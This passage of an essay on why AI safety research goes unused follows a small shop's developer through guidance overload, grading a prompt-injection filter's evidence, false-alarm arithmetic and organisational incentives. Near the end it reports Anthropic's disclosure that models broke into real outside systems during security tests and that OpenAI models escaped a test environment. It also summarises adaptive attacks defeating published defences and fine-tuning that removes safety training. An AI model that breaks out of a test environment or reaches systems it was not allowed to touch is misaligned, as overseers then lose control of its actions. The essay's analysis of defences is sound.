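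This is weak evidence. ISO 42001 is a management standard rather than a research finding. It dates from 2023, so someone would have to check that it existed when the dismissals happened. A manager might also have approved the system's list without reading it, like the tired control-room operator that Thapa and colleagues describe.

Gao and colleagues infer a gap in knowledge from the fact that research is plentiful and failures are still frequent. They would see the same pattern if developers knew the research but had nobody to apply it, or if the research didn't work outside the laboratory. To test their explanation, they would need to show for each incident that a suitable technique was already public, that it would have worked in that system at a price the company could pay, and that nobody there had come across it. They didn't do this, and they acknowledge that their interviewees didn't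 necessarily build the systems in the database.

They also point out that 15.1% of incidents involved both an unreliable model and irresponsible or unintended use, and take this as a sign that companies are widely adopting AI too early. But two unrelated problems this common would occur together by chance in about 15.5% of incidents (0.503 × 0.309).

The claim that research could have prevented *some* failures is still very probably true, because a few good examples are enough to support it. We don't know how many failures it could have prevented, or how many of those happened because nobody found the research. OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o is arguably a better example than the dismissals, but OpenAI already had related research under way, so a better search would not have helped.

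### Five problems with guidance

The shop's developer might give up on research papers and look for ready-made guidance. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the first of CSET's two reports, examines 52 such documents and discusses five problems with them. The 2026 guide lists the same five problems.

| Problem | How the shop's developer would meet it | Does it hinder finding or use? |
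|---|---|---|
| Information overload | There are more documents than she can read | Finding |
| Disparate sources | Their recommendations overlap and sometimes conflict | Finding, and deciding whom to believe |
| Inaccessible language | She doesn't know the terms to search for, or can't follow the text once she has it | Both |
| Missing implementation detail | She learns that she must protect personal data, but not how | Use |
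| One set of advice for all | The steps assume departments that the shop doesn't have | Use |

The 52 documents contained 7,741 recommendations, about 149 each. At one minute per recommendation, a single document takes two and a half hours, which fits into the developer's afternoon. All 52 take 129 hours, more than three working weeks, and a minute is barely enough to read a recommendation, let alone decide whether it applies to a chatbot. The documents overlap, so she could probably stop after a few without missing as much as the total suggests, but she can't tell which few to read. The CSET team merged the whole collection into 258 recommendations, which would take a little over four hours at the same pace.

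Better searching wouldn't solve the last two problems, missing detail and advice meant to suit everyone. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that Colorado's AI law requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment, but doesn't explain how to assess an effect on, say, employment. CSET notes that standards and best practices often assume a large, well-resourced organisation. A company with one developer could find and understand such a document but still be unable to follow it.

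CSET says the 2025 report addresses overload, disparate sources and language, and the 2026 guide addresses the missing detail. The fifth problem remains, and CSET plans to address parts of it later. Each document meant to reduce overload is also one more that practitioners have to find. For example, Eisenberg and colleagues published a unified framework of 42 controls six months before CSET published its own.

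### What computer security has measured

Researchers in computer security have measured the quality of advice. From their 614 useful documents, Redmiles and colleagues extracted 374 distinct pieces of advice, such as using a password manager. They then asked 1,586 people, chosen to resemble the US population, how difficult, disruptive and time-consuming each piece would be and how confident they were that they could follow it. Forty-one security professionals judged whether the advice would make a typical user safer. At least three people rated each piece on each question.

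The individual pieces of advice did well. Users gave only 49 of the 374 the worst rating on any of the four measures, and the professionals considered 89% effective. Choosing among them was harder. At least one professional ranked each of 118 pieces among the five most important things a user should do. Users put 146 among their top three, and their priorities had little or no relation to the professionals'.

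The figure of 118 may be high partly because of the method. Forty-one people with five choices each could name up to 205 different pieces of advice without any of them being inconsistent, and the average professional rated only 38 of the 374 pieces, so few could compare the whole list. The experts' answers on passwords are harder to excuse. Everyone who rated the advice to change a password only if it has been compromised called it harmful, although the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already adopted that advice. If specialists miss a change in the best-known guidance in their own field, it is understandable that a shop's developer would miss a paper on memorisation.

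Redmiles and colleagues also tested comprehension by removing words from the documents and asking readers to fill them in. Academic publications were among the hardest to understand, with average scores below 40%. In an earlier study, Redmiles, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *First Steps Toward Measuring the Readability of Security Advice*, had scored 1,878 documents with a standard formula:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

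Fewer than a quarter were as easy to read as *Reader's Digest*. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so it would rate "set ε to 5" as very easy to read, even for someone who doesn't know what ε means.

*Security Best Practices* (Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) similarly examined advice for professionals, in this case makers of internet-connected devices such as smart light bulbs and door locks. The UK government had gathered the advice from 69 documents by 49 organisations. The researchers removed exact duplicates and sorted the remaining 1,013 items by whether each described an actionable practice. They define a practice as a specific means to a desired outcome. "Communicate securely" is an outcome, because it doesn't specify what the manufacturer should do.

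Only 32% of the items, or roughly 324, were actionable. Of those, 73% applied when the manufacturer develops the software, which leaves fewer than 90 for all other stages, including installing, using and disposing of the device. A company that only buys such devices would find very little it could use in the collection.

*Systematic Analysis and Comparison of Security Advice as Datasets* (Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) examines the UK's code of practice for connected devices. The code's 13 guidelines are mostly goals, although it presents them as "practical steps", and the one on keeping software updated covers five separate topics. For technical detail, the code directs manufacturers to 1,013 items of advice, sorted by guideline but with no indication of which to use. Each guideline has an average of 78 items, of which about 25 would be actionable if the actionable items were evenly spread.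 Bellman and van Oorschot knew of no direct test of whether the intended readers can select which items to use. A later European standard built on the same guidelines comes closer to describing practices, but it often refers readers to entire documents without giving a page or section.

The UK code states outcomes so that manufacturers can find their own solutions. A goal such as having no default passwords lasts longer than instructions for one product, and suits a factory and a start-up equally well. But a goal only helps readers who already know how to reach it, and a specialist in door locks may not.

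Barrera and colleagues found most advice unactionable, while users in Redmiles and colleagues' study thought most of it fairly easy to act on. The two teams measured different things. Redmiles and colleagues excluded documents without actionable advice, then asked users how hard the remaining advice would be to follow. Barrera and colleagues kept everything and judged the wording themselves. People may also feel able to follow advice that doesn't specify an action, such as the item in Redmiles and colleagues' study about being wary of emails from trusted institutions.

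Neither team studied AI guidance, so we can't assume the 32% figure holds for it, but their methods could be applied to it. Researchers could sort the 7,741 AI recommendations by the same definition of a practice, then ask developers to pick out the ones that would stop a chatbot from leaking addresses.

### Asking an AI assistant instead

The shop's developer might now describe the leak to an AI assistant in her own words instead of using a search engine. A good answer would mention memorisation and access control even if she knew neither term.

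This looks like a real solution to the vocabulary problem, and it should help with overload as well. If the assistant suggests ten techniques and she takes an hour to check each against its source, she spends ten hours instead of 129. She can also ask for a version that suits a shop with one developer, which no published framework offers her. People in the field already use language models for related work. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees had a model write test questions, and Eisenberg and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to help merge overlapping lists of risks.

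The studies of security advice give some reasons for caution about relying on an assistant. An assistant learns from much the same text that human readers find, and outdated rules, such as regular password changes, may well outnumber the corrections in that text. An assistant that searches current sources could avoid this if it picks the right ones. Setting priorities is harder, because if professionals don't agree on the five most important measures, an assistant has no settled order to reproduce, though it may offer one anyway. The quality of its advice also depends on how well the developer describes her system. If she doesn't mention that the chatbot can read the order database, the assistant may give her a good explanation of how to mask training data while the chatbot continues to leak addresses.

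Redmiles and colleagues collected their ratings in 2019, too early to settle how well assistants do. A useful experiment would give the same leak to two groups of developers, only one of them with an assistant, and have privacy engineers score the proposed fixes without knowing which group proposed them. The experimenters would also have to check some months later what was running. Gao and colleagues suggest future research on tools that filter guidance according to a developer's question. They mention TaskNavigator, an older tool that helps programmers find the parts of software documentation relevant to a task.

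An assistant also can't help until someone asks it a question. This developer has a question because a customer complained. Some analysts interviewed by Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed their software libraries were safe, so they would have had no question to ask. One person interviewed by Gao and colleagues admitted that he had ended up dealing only with problems he could see.

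## Judging whether a published technique deserves use

Suppose the shop's developer finds a paper on a filter that screens customers' messages before they reach the chatbot and blocks attempts to trick it into revealing addresses. The reported results are excellent. She has to judge whether the filter would work in her shop, and a sceptic would advise her to assume it won't until somebody shows otherwise.

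A sceptic can also turn this doubt against the whole idea of a gap between research and practice. Perhaps practitioners ignore so many techniques because nobody has shown that these work outside the papers that introduced them. The argument has three premises:

1. An organisation should adopt a technique only after someone has shown that it works in conditions like the organisation's own.
2. For many published techniques, nobody has shown this.
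3. This is why organisations leave those techniques unused.

If the argument is right, most unused techniques would not have helped. Suppose 50 of 1,000 published techniques would help a company, and it uses only 40 of those. It leaves 96% of the published techniques unused, but only ten of them would have helped.

### Where the evidence is missing and where it isn't

The second premise is largely true of defences against deliberate attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke through 12 recently published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, although the original papers for most of them had reported almost no successful attacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for policymakers, describes the limited evidence on how safeguards perform in real use as a key challenge. It also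 calls for research on how well safeguards hold up for small and medium-sized companies, which would include the shop.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that more testing can't fully solve this. They start with ordinary software, where a program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible routes, so testers try some and infer the reliability of the rest. To do that, they have to assume how errors are spread over the untested routes, because nobody knows. Predicting a language model's future answers from a sample has the same weakness. The argument works against companies that promise safety, but the shop doesn't need a guarantee, and nobody asks for one from a medicine either. The shop only needs to know whether the filter would probably do more good than harm.

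Other techniques need much less proof. If a database releases an order only to the logged-in customer who placed it, no cleverly worded message will get a stranger's address out of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, describes the science on child safety and image-based abuse as comparatively mature, with the main constraints being standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can easily strip out. Casper and Mindermann also write in their summary that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, though they name none there.

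The third premise, about why organisations leave techniques unused, is the weakest. The security analysts who told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they assumed their software libraries were safe had never looked for a defence, so they hadn't rejected one for lack of good evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsolved problems by whether experts disagree about the science, new safety practices clash with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what experts already agree on. The sceptic's argument explains only the first kind. Ziosi and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, so it can't show how common each kind is.

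The sceptic could drop the third premise without weakening the argument much, since it hardly matters why nobody uses a technique that doesn't work. But a technique may work even if nobody has shown that it does. How an organisation should treat unproven techniques depends on the first premise, and so on how much evidence it is reasonable to demand.

### What the paper would have to report

At a minimum, the developer needs to know how well the filter stops realistic attacks, how often it raises false alarms, what it costs to run, how much it inconveniences customers, and whether the published results apply to the model and version she rents.

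A realistic attacker tries more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past a filter and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A paper that reports only "90% blocked" leaves this out. Bengio and colleagues include a chart that counts successes within ten attempts, which is closer to what a realistic attacker would achieve. It covers prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The success rate fell over that period but was still fairly high, and the figures come from the models' own developers.

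Running costs are easy to overlook because the researchers paid them only once. A filter uses extra computing power on every message, including the harmless ones. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per message, a million messages would cost $1,000.

A technique can make a system less useful in ways that a security test won't detect. A filter that blocks every message containing an address would also block customers who want to change their delivery address. Unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, can also damage its other abilities. Sandboxing limits what an AI agent can do to the outside world, which makes some jobs impossible for it.

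The filter was probably tested on a different model, and even the supplier's built-in safeguards may not work as they did in the supplier's tests. Spelda and Stritecky cite experiments in which further training on fewer than 100 examples broke a model's safety training. Harmless examples could weaken it too, so a shop that fine-tunes its chatbot on old support conversations might make it less safe even if none of them are harmful. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that safety training also works less well in languages that made up little of a chatbot's training text.

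### When 99% of decisions are right and 99% of alarms are wrong

Suppose the paper does report false alarms, and the filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it gets 1,890 out of 2,000 right, or 94.5%.

One in 10,000 requests to the shop is an attack, the same rate as harmful answers in the output filter's live traffic. In a million requests, the filter catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

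Overall accuracy hides the problem. The filter is right about 99% of the million requests, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99%. Catching more attacks wouldn't help much, because even if the filter caught all 100, just under 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarms from 1% of normal requests to 0.01% would raise that share to 47% with the catch rate unchanged.

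Researchers need a large test to demonstrate such a low rate. If a filter raises no false alarms on n normal requests, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n (at the usual 95% confidence level). A filter with no false alarms on 1,000 requests could therefore have a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million requests. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need a test of about 30,000 requests with no false alarms.

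Whether the filter is usable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the developer takes two minutes to read each flagged message, a million requests will mean 336 hours of reading, or almost four hours for every attack she finds. She can't do this and run the shop's software too. If the filter blocks flagged messages automatically, it turns away about 111 normal requests for every attack it stops. That could be acceptable if an attack would otherwise obtain instructions for a weapon, but not if it would only get the chatbot to write a rude poem.

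A milder response makes the same filter much more useful. The chatbot could ask the sender of a flagged message to log in again, which would slightly annoy 1% of normal customers. It could also pass flagged messages to a slower, more expensive second check. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 81 attacks and about 100 normal requests remain flagged, so 45% of the final alarms are real. Two checks that look for the same suspicious words would do worse, because they would tend to be wrong about the same messages.

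The developer could also count alarms by account. If false alarms occur at random, a normal customer who sends 20 messages has about a one in 1,000 chance of setting off three or more. Someone who sends 20 attacks would set off about 18 alarms. The filter is therefore a decent way to find persistent attackers, though an attacker may get an address before the developer closes the account.

### How medicine grades evidence

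Doctors also have to decide whether a study's result will hold for their own patients. The most widely used system for rating evidence is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It produces evidence grades, which are levels of confidence that a treatment has the claimed effect.

*Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that reviewers begin with a question, which must name a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. "Does this drug work?" is too vague, but "Does this drug prevent more strokes than aspirin in people over 70?" is specific enough. Reviewers then grade the evidence for each outcome separately, across all the relevant studies. A drug can therefore have strong evidence that it prevents strokes but weak evidence about its side effects.

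*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts randomised trials at high certainty and other studies of treatments at low certainty. When doctors or patients choose the treatment, the people who get it may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment can't remove. Studies with no comparison group almost always drop to very low certainty.

Reviewers can then lower the grade for any of five reasons, which *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* lists in a discussion of animal experiments:

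- the studies have flaws that could bias their results;
- the results disagree and nobody can explain why;
- the estimates are imprecise, for example because the studies were small;
- the evidence is indirect, as when researchers studied different patients or a different outcome;
- researchers may have left unfavourable results unpublished.

They can also raise the grade of well-conducted studies that weren't randomised if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if a likely bias would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

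The result is one of four grades. "High" means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means it is probably close, "low" means it may be substantially different, and "very low" means it is probably substantially different.

How strongly to recommend the treatment is a separate judgement. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) calls a recommendation strong when the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks and conditional when the balance is less clear. The judgement depends on the certainty of the evidence and on patients' values, and a policy for a whole population should also consider cost, feasibility and fairness. A treatment with high-certainty evidence of a tiny benefit may receive only a conditional recommendation. Low-certainty evidence leads to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances.

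Reviewers using the system still have to exercise judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review team that considered a study at high risk of bias if it had a single serious flaw, and another that required three. They admit that nobody knows how often such a risk leads to actual bias. The system's advantage is that readers can see the reviewers' judgements and disagree with particular ones.

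### Grading the shop's filter

The developer can borrow GRADE's questions, although GRADE wasn't designed for software. The population is the people who message her chatbot, including attackers. The intervention is the filter, and the comparison is the same chatbot without it. The outcomes she cares about are leaked addresses, wrongly blocked customers, delay, and cost.

The starting level is debatable. Researchers can run identical prompts with and without a filter, so the two groups don't differ in the way that groups of patients do. A laboratory test might therefore start at high, like a randomised trial, but it would lose that grade, mainly because the evidence is indirect. The table shows how a typical paper might fare.

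| Outcome | Likely evidence | Reasons to lower the grade | Plausible grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks prevented | A fixed set of attacks, run with and without the filter | The inventors chose the attacks; nobody adapted them to the filter; the model was a different one | Very low |
| Normal requests blocked | One or two thousand harmless test prompts | The prompts don't resemble customers' messages; there are too few to measure a low rate | Low |
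| Delay and cost | Timings on the researchers' computers | Her hardware and traffic differ | Moderate |

The developer can improve the second grade herself. Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that only the treatment can cause. Their example is a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, in which 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel within 30 days. Bowel perforation is so rare without the procedure that the researchers didn't need a comparison group. A filter's false alarms are the same kind of harm, since a chatbot without the filter has none. The developer can run the filter silently for a month, let every message through, and read a random sample of the ones it would have blocked. That would give her good evidence about false alarms on her own chatbot.

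Good evidence on leaks is harder to get. She could send a random half of her customers' conversations through the filter and count the leaks in each half. With half a million requests in each half, she would expect 50 attacks per half. If a fifth of attacks succeed without the filter, that means ten leaks without it and about one with it, enough to show a difference. But a small shop may take years to receive a million requests, and customers would reasonably object to an experiment that waits for their addresses to leak. Attackers could also move to the unprotected half by opening new accounts. A frontier developer has the traffic for such a trial, and it could use invented customer records and hire people to try to extract them.

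The evidence lacks an independent test by people who adapt their attacks to the filter, results on the model she uses, and a count of leaks instead of blocked prompts. Without these, GRADE would support at most a conditional recommendation for shops like hers.

### "Very effective", with reservations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is probably the best-known attempt to state how well AI safeguards work. In a table, Bengio and colleagues give each safeguard a sentence or so on its merits and another on its limits. They call content filters "a very effective way to reduce accidental harms and misuse risks", but note that they need extra computing power and are vulnerable to some attacks. They describe adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, as "effective", but add that "robustness challenges persist". They also say that monitoring a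 model's written reasoning is effective for spotting flaws but can be unreliable.

The table has no scale for these words, so a reader can't tell whether "very effective" means that filters stop a large share of attacks, that many good studies agree they stop some, or both. GRADE would separate the size of the effect from the certainty of the evidence. The table cites one source for the claim about filters, and elsewhere in the chapter Bengio and colleagues stress that evidence from real use is limited.

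The two statements are compatible if they concern different outcomes. In the text after the table, Bengio and colleagues explain that monitoring and control tools, including filters, can prevent many unintentional harms but are weaker against attacks designed to defeat them. A graded version could give filters two entries, perhaps a large effect with moderate certainty for accidental harm and an unknown effect with low certainty for determined attackers. The shop's developer, who worries about people trying to extract addresses, would need the second entry. If she read only the words "very effective", she could easily buy a filter without learning that it is weaker against deliberate attacks.

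In fairness, the report covers far more than safeguards, and formally reviewing every technique in the table would be a huge job. Its readers are also mostly policymakers, who may need an overview more than advice on what to buy. A foreword to an earlier update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated more plainly that it is often unclear how well current measures prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between applications. This variation is a reason to put a date and a model version next to any grade.

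### When weak evidence is enough

Organisations also take a risk if they wait, as the sceptic argued in the first premise, until someone has shown that a technique works in conditions like theirs. Customers' addresses can leak while researchers plan the trial. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

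Medicine allows action on poor evidence. The guideline *Chemoprophylaxis, diagnosis, treatments, and discharge management of COVID-19* has a grade, 1C, for strong recommendations based on low- or very low-quality evidence. The panel could use it when the benefits clearly outweighed the risks and burdens.

A rough calculation shows why this can make sense for the shop. Let H be the harm the developer expects from attacks in a year, r the share of it that she expects the filter to prevent, and C the yearly cost of the filter, including the customers it annoys. The filter is worth having if

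r × H > C

Suppose that attacks cost the shop $10,000 in an average year. She thinks the filter has a one in four chance of working in practice, and that if it works it will prevent 80% of the harm. Then r is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the filter is worth $2,000 a year to her. If it costs $1,200 a year, she should install it even though she thinks it probably doesn't work. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would have trouble estimating any of them, but a low chance of success isn't in itself a reason to reject a technique.

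Being able to stop improves the odds further. A three-month trial costs $300, and if customers complain or hired testers easily get past the filter, she can switch it off and keep the other $900. This only works if she decides in advance what would make her stop and sets a date to check. She also has to keep the access check on the database. If she removes it because she now has the filter, she replaces a well-understood protection with a doubtful one, which raises H.

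Small drawbacks add up when several measures are used together. Ten filters that each wrongly flag 1% of normal requests would together flag almost 10%, if their mistakes are independent. Each filter could pass the test above on its own and the full set could still make the chatbot unbearable, so she should work out C for a new filter with the existing ones already running.

Weak evidence doesn't justify an action that can't be undone. A company can repair a safeguard on a model it hosts the day the safeguard fails, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model it has released. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have begun to use training methods meant to make open-weight models resist tampering, but that researchers have disabled safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples. If a company will publish a model anyway, adding one of these methods is sensible even if the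 evidence for it is poor. Publishing a dangerous model because the method is supposed to make it safe would require far better evidence than anyone has.

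## Why organisations leave known techniques unused

The shop's developer had to find a filter and then decide whether to believe the paper about it. Many people in larger organisations have already taken both steps. They know of a safeguard, think it would help and recommend it to others, but their own organisation still doesn't use it.

### What security staff recommend and what they run

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people in 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had experience with language models and worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Many used the models for jobs such as drafting incident reports or summarising news about threats. The interviewers discussed with each person five risks of using a language model in this work, including invented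 facts, leaked data and excessive trust in the model, and asked how they would reduce each one.

| Safeguard | What interviewees thought of it | What they reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents to draw on | Came up in almost every interview as a remedy for invented facts | One person used it |
| Fine-tuning on security data | A remedy for many problems at once | Nobody had done it |
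| Running the model on the organisation's own servers | Almost all agreed that it would easily prevent leaks | 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services |
| Human review of the model's output | Most insisted on it | Standing practice, though a few admitted skipping it |

The reasons differ from row to row. Interviewees said they lacked the data, resources or expertise for fine-tuning, and one analyst called it "disproportionate", so they seem to have been right to ignore it. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the cloud services, because these teams already look after sensitive systems, and one security chief described protecting a locally hosted model as "daily business". Interviewees blamed the skipped reviews on time pressure, tiredness and habit. The model is right often enough that people stop checking, though nobody decided that they should.

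Many also felt they had to adopt language models quickly because competitors and attackers were doing so. Staff didn't always follow written rules. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said staff forwarded data to their private email accounts so they could put it into ChatGPT.

The gap between advice and practice is probably smaller than the table suggests. Interviewees named these safeguards because a researcher asked for some, and naming a safeguard takes less conviction than proposing it to a manager. An analyst who only summarises public threat reports has little to leak, so a cloud service may be fine. Thurner and colleagues also warn that interviewees may have hidden unauthorised use or exaggerated how carefully they check. They add that the volunteers were probably keener on language models than their colleagues, and that most came from Western Europe. They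 didn't design the study to compare what organisations had deployed. Still, a document explaining that sensitive data is safer on one's own servers would have taught the interviewees very little.

### Six years of asking practitioners

Researchers have collected far more evidence of this kind on responsible AI, the industry's name for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability of AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies do this work.

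The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases by keyword. In broader databases such as PubMed and Web of Science, they looked at the first 300 results for each query. They then followed citations to and from the papers they had found until they found no new ones. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, date from between 2018 and August 2025, and study people who work on AI in industry, through interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods. This ruled out papers that only present a tool and studies that cover only public-sector developers, academics or users. The oldest papers that qualified are from 2019.

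The collection mostly records what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the most common method (106 papers, with an average of 27 people in each), followed by surveys (28 papers) and workshops (26). Three papers involved watching people at work, and only two involved a controlled experiment.

Some of the review's figures are inconsistent. In one passage, about 80% of the papers (130 of 161) include participants from the United States, but in another the share is 38.42%. The reported spread in the size of the interview studies is also too large for the stated range of 12 to 55 people. On either count, the papers clearly lean towards Western countries, since only nine include anyone from Asia. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, so their findings may not apply to companies that work with language models, and Deng and colleagues call for more research inside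 frontier developers. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review.

### More awareness, the same complaints

Deng and colleagues separate awareness (recognising that something like fairness matters) from knowledge (having the skills to act on it) and attitudes (how much weight it gets against speed or accuracy). Awareness has grown since studies from 2019 to 2022, in which many developers had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until a researcher asked. The review cites Holstein and colleagues (2019), who describe companies that dealt with bias only after outsiders reported it, and Rakova and colleagues (2021), who describe practitioners whose companies had no coherent policy and whose jobs in the field were insecure.

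More recent participants can usually explain why the subject matters, whether or not it is part of their job. The best evidence of a real change comes from one researcher's interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Most other comparisons are between different samples. A 2024 survey, for example, found more concern about fairness than Holstein and colleagues had found five years earlier.

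Companies have also created jobs for AI ethics specialists, policy analysts and engineers who work on these problems. Fairness testing that used to begin with "water cooler conversations" now follows set procedures at some companies. Before 2022, few study participants knew the free toolkits for measuring fairness, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. Since 2023, researchers have met many who use them and adapt them to their own products. Some of this change may be due to who takes part in the studies. Once a company has a responsible AI team, researchers know whom to invite, and the team's members are the people most likely to use a toolkit.

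More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the expertise or training to do the work well, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than building and releasing products. At least 81 papers must therefore report both. These figures only count papers that mention each obstacle, so they can't show which one keeps more techniques from being used.

### Who pays, who gains and who may delay a release

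A product team can know exactly what a safeguard would achieve and still have good reasons, from where it sits, to leave it out. The shop's developer could decide about her filter by comparing r × H, the harm it would prevent, with its cost C, because the shop bears most of both. In a larger company, whoever makes the decision often bears only a share a of the harm. To that person, the safeguard looks worthwhile only if

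a × r × H > C

Suppose a safety check would delay a product by two weeks, cost the product team $40,000, and prevent $200,000 of harm. Of that harm, $150,000 would have fallen on customers, $40,000 on the company's legal and support departments, and $10,000 on the product team. The check is worth it for everyone taken together. A chief executive who counts only the company's money would compare a $50,000 benefit with the $40,000 cost and approve the check. A product manager who answers only for the team's budget would compare a $10,000 benefit with the same cost and reject it. They agree on every number, so better evidence wouldn't change the product manager's mind unless it showed that the harm was more than four times as large. Many managers also care about customers for their own sake, and would count some of the harm to them as well.

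The practitioners in the review similarly report that people who test for bias or privacy problems usually have to work within a timetable and budget set by the model developers or product teams, and often have time for only a superficial test. When they ask for something that would cost money or delay a launch, managers push back. Few companies have review boards that could in principle object, and many of these boards lack clear authority. So a tester who finds a serious problem two days before a launch may only be able to write a memo. The product manager, whose own targets probably depend on the launch date, then decides what to do.

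Performance reviews can make this worse, because reviewers can see a missed launch date but not an incident that a test prevented. In several studies, practitioners said that colleagues avoid responsible AI work and choose projects with more resources. Those who stay in this work often take on tasks outside their role, which many papers link to burnout. When weak incentives lead people to leave, the company also loses their experience.

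Rewards change how people work. Some companies now count good documentation towards performance targets, and their employees have kept up this laborious work. But such targets may lead people to write documents that nobody uses, and practitioners in several studies worry that their work is turning into box-ticking. In finance, human resources and health care, companies have formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

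Start-ups have fewer managers to persuade, but they also have less money. Their staff recognise the value of testing for bias, yet the company is trying to survive and may go bankrupt before any harm comes to light. Putting off the test may therefore be rational for the company, even if it is bad for customers.

Organisations can change their priorities when the people who decide stand to benefit. Some teams put more effort into explaining their models once they saw that customers wanted explanations. Privacy consistently ranked first in the four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns, and Deng and colleagues connect this with existing privacy laws.

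### Toolkits in untrained hands

A team with a mandate and a budget can still get a test wrong. Fairness toolkits are a good example because their numbers look easy to interpret.

Suppose a company uses a model to shortlist job applicants from two groups of 100 people. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. The model shortlists 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from group A, and 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people from group B. Two common measures of fairness are

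disparate impact = share of B shortlisted / share of A shortlisted = 20% / 50% = 0.4

equal opportunity gap = share of qualified A shortlisted − share of qualified B shortlisted = 80% − 80% = 0

The model is perfectly fair by the second measure but does badly by the first, since under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, anything below 0.8 is a warning sign. Both calculations are correct, but the second relies on the company's definition of "qualified". If that definition is biased, a gap of zero is little evidence that the model is fair.

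In four interview studies published between 2021 and 2025, practitioners who wanted to use such toolkits often didn't understand these differences. The review also describes an earlier study by Balayn and colleagues (2023), in which many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without knowing what it meant, then tried to justify their model with the ones they had picked. A team doing this with the shortlisting model could report the gap of zero and leave out the 0.4. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the team was confused or wanted to launch on time.

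Some practitioners deleted the column for sex from their data and considered the problem of bias solved. But a model can often infer sex from what remains, such as first names or career breaks, and without the column the team can't compare results for men and women. In a 2020 experiment on tools that explain a model's decisions, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand too much and used them to explain away the model's suspicious behaviour. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same habit.

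Training would help, but a glossary probably wouldn't be enough, because people need to know which measure suits a hiring decision and what to do when two measures disagree.

### When the company does the research itself

Frontier developers should know safety techniques better than anyone else, since their own staff write much of the research. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The tests were supposed to run in a simulation without internet access, and the prompts described them that way. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner whose test environment it was using, and neither noticed. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, after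 OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

The precautions that could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, are mostly ordinary and don't take research to think of. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before a test begins, monitoring the logs while it runs and reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards. It also thinks clear instructions about which systems were in bounds would probably have helped.

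Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, says that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has since added a program that blocks a model's attempts to get out and alerts a person, and has moved its high-risk internal security tests to stronger isolation. It has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to verifying before every test that the environment is sealed, stating the limits in the prompt, and monitoring the model in real time.

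Anthropic announced these changes 39 days after it stopped its security tests. A company that can make them so quickly probably already knew how to make most of them.

Lack of money or authority is also a poor explanation. In April, Anthropic had made security a company-wide priority, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. It had also frozen all changes to the environments where it trains its models for about a month, so its staff clearly had the power to delay important work. Anthropic admits that the security effort missed evaluations, especially those involving third parties. Each organisation may have assumed that the other had closed the connection, much as nobody takes responsibility for the update in Thapa and colleagues' control-room example.

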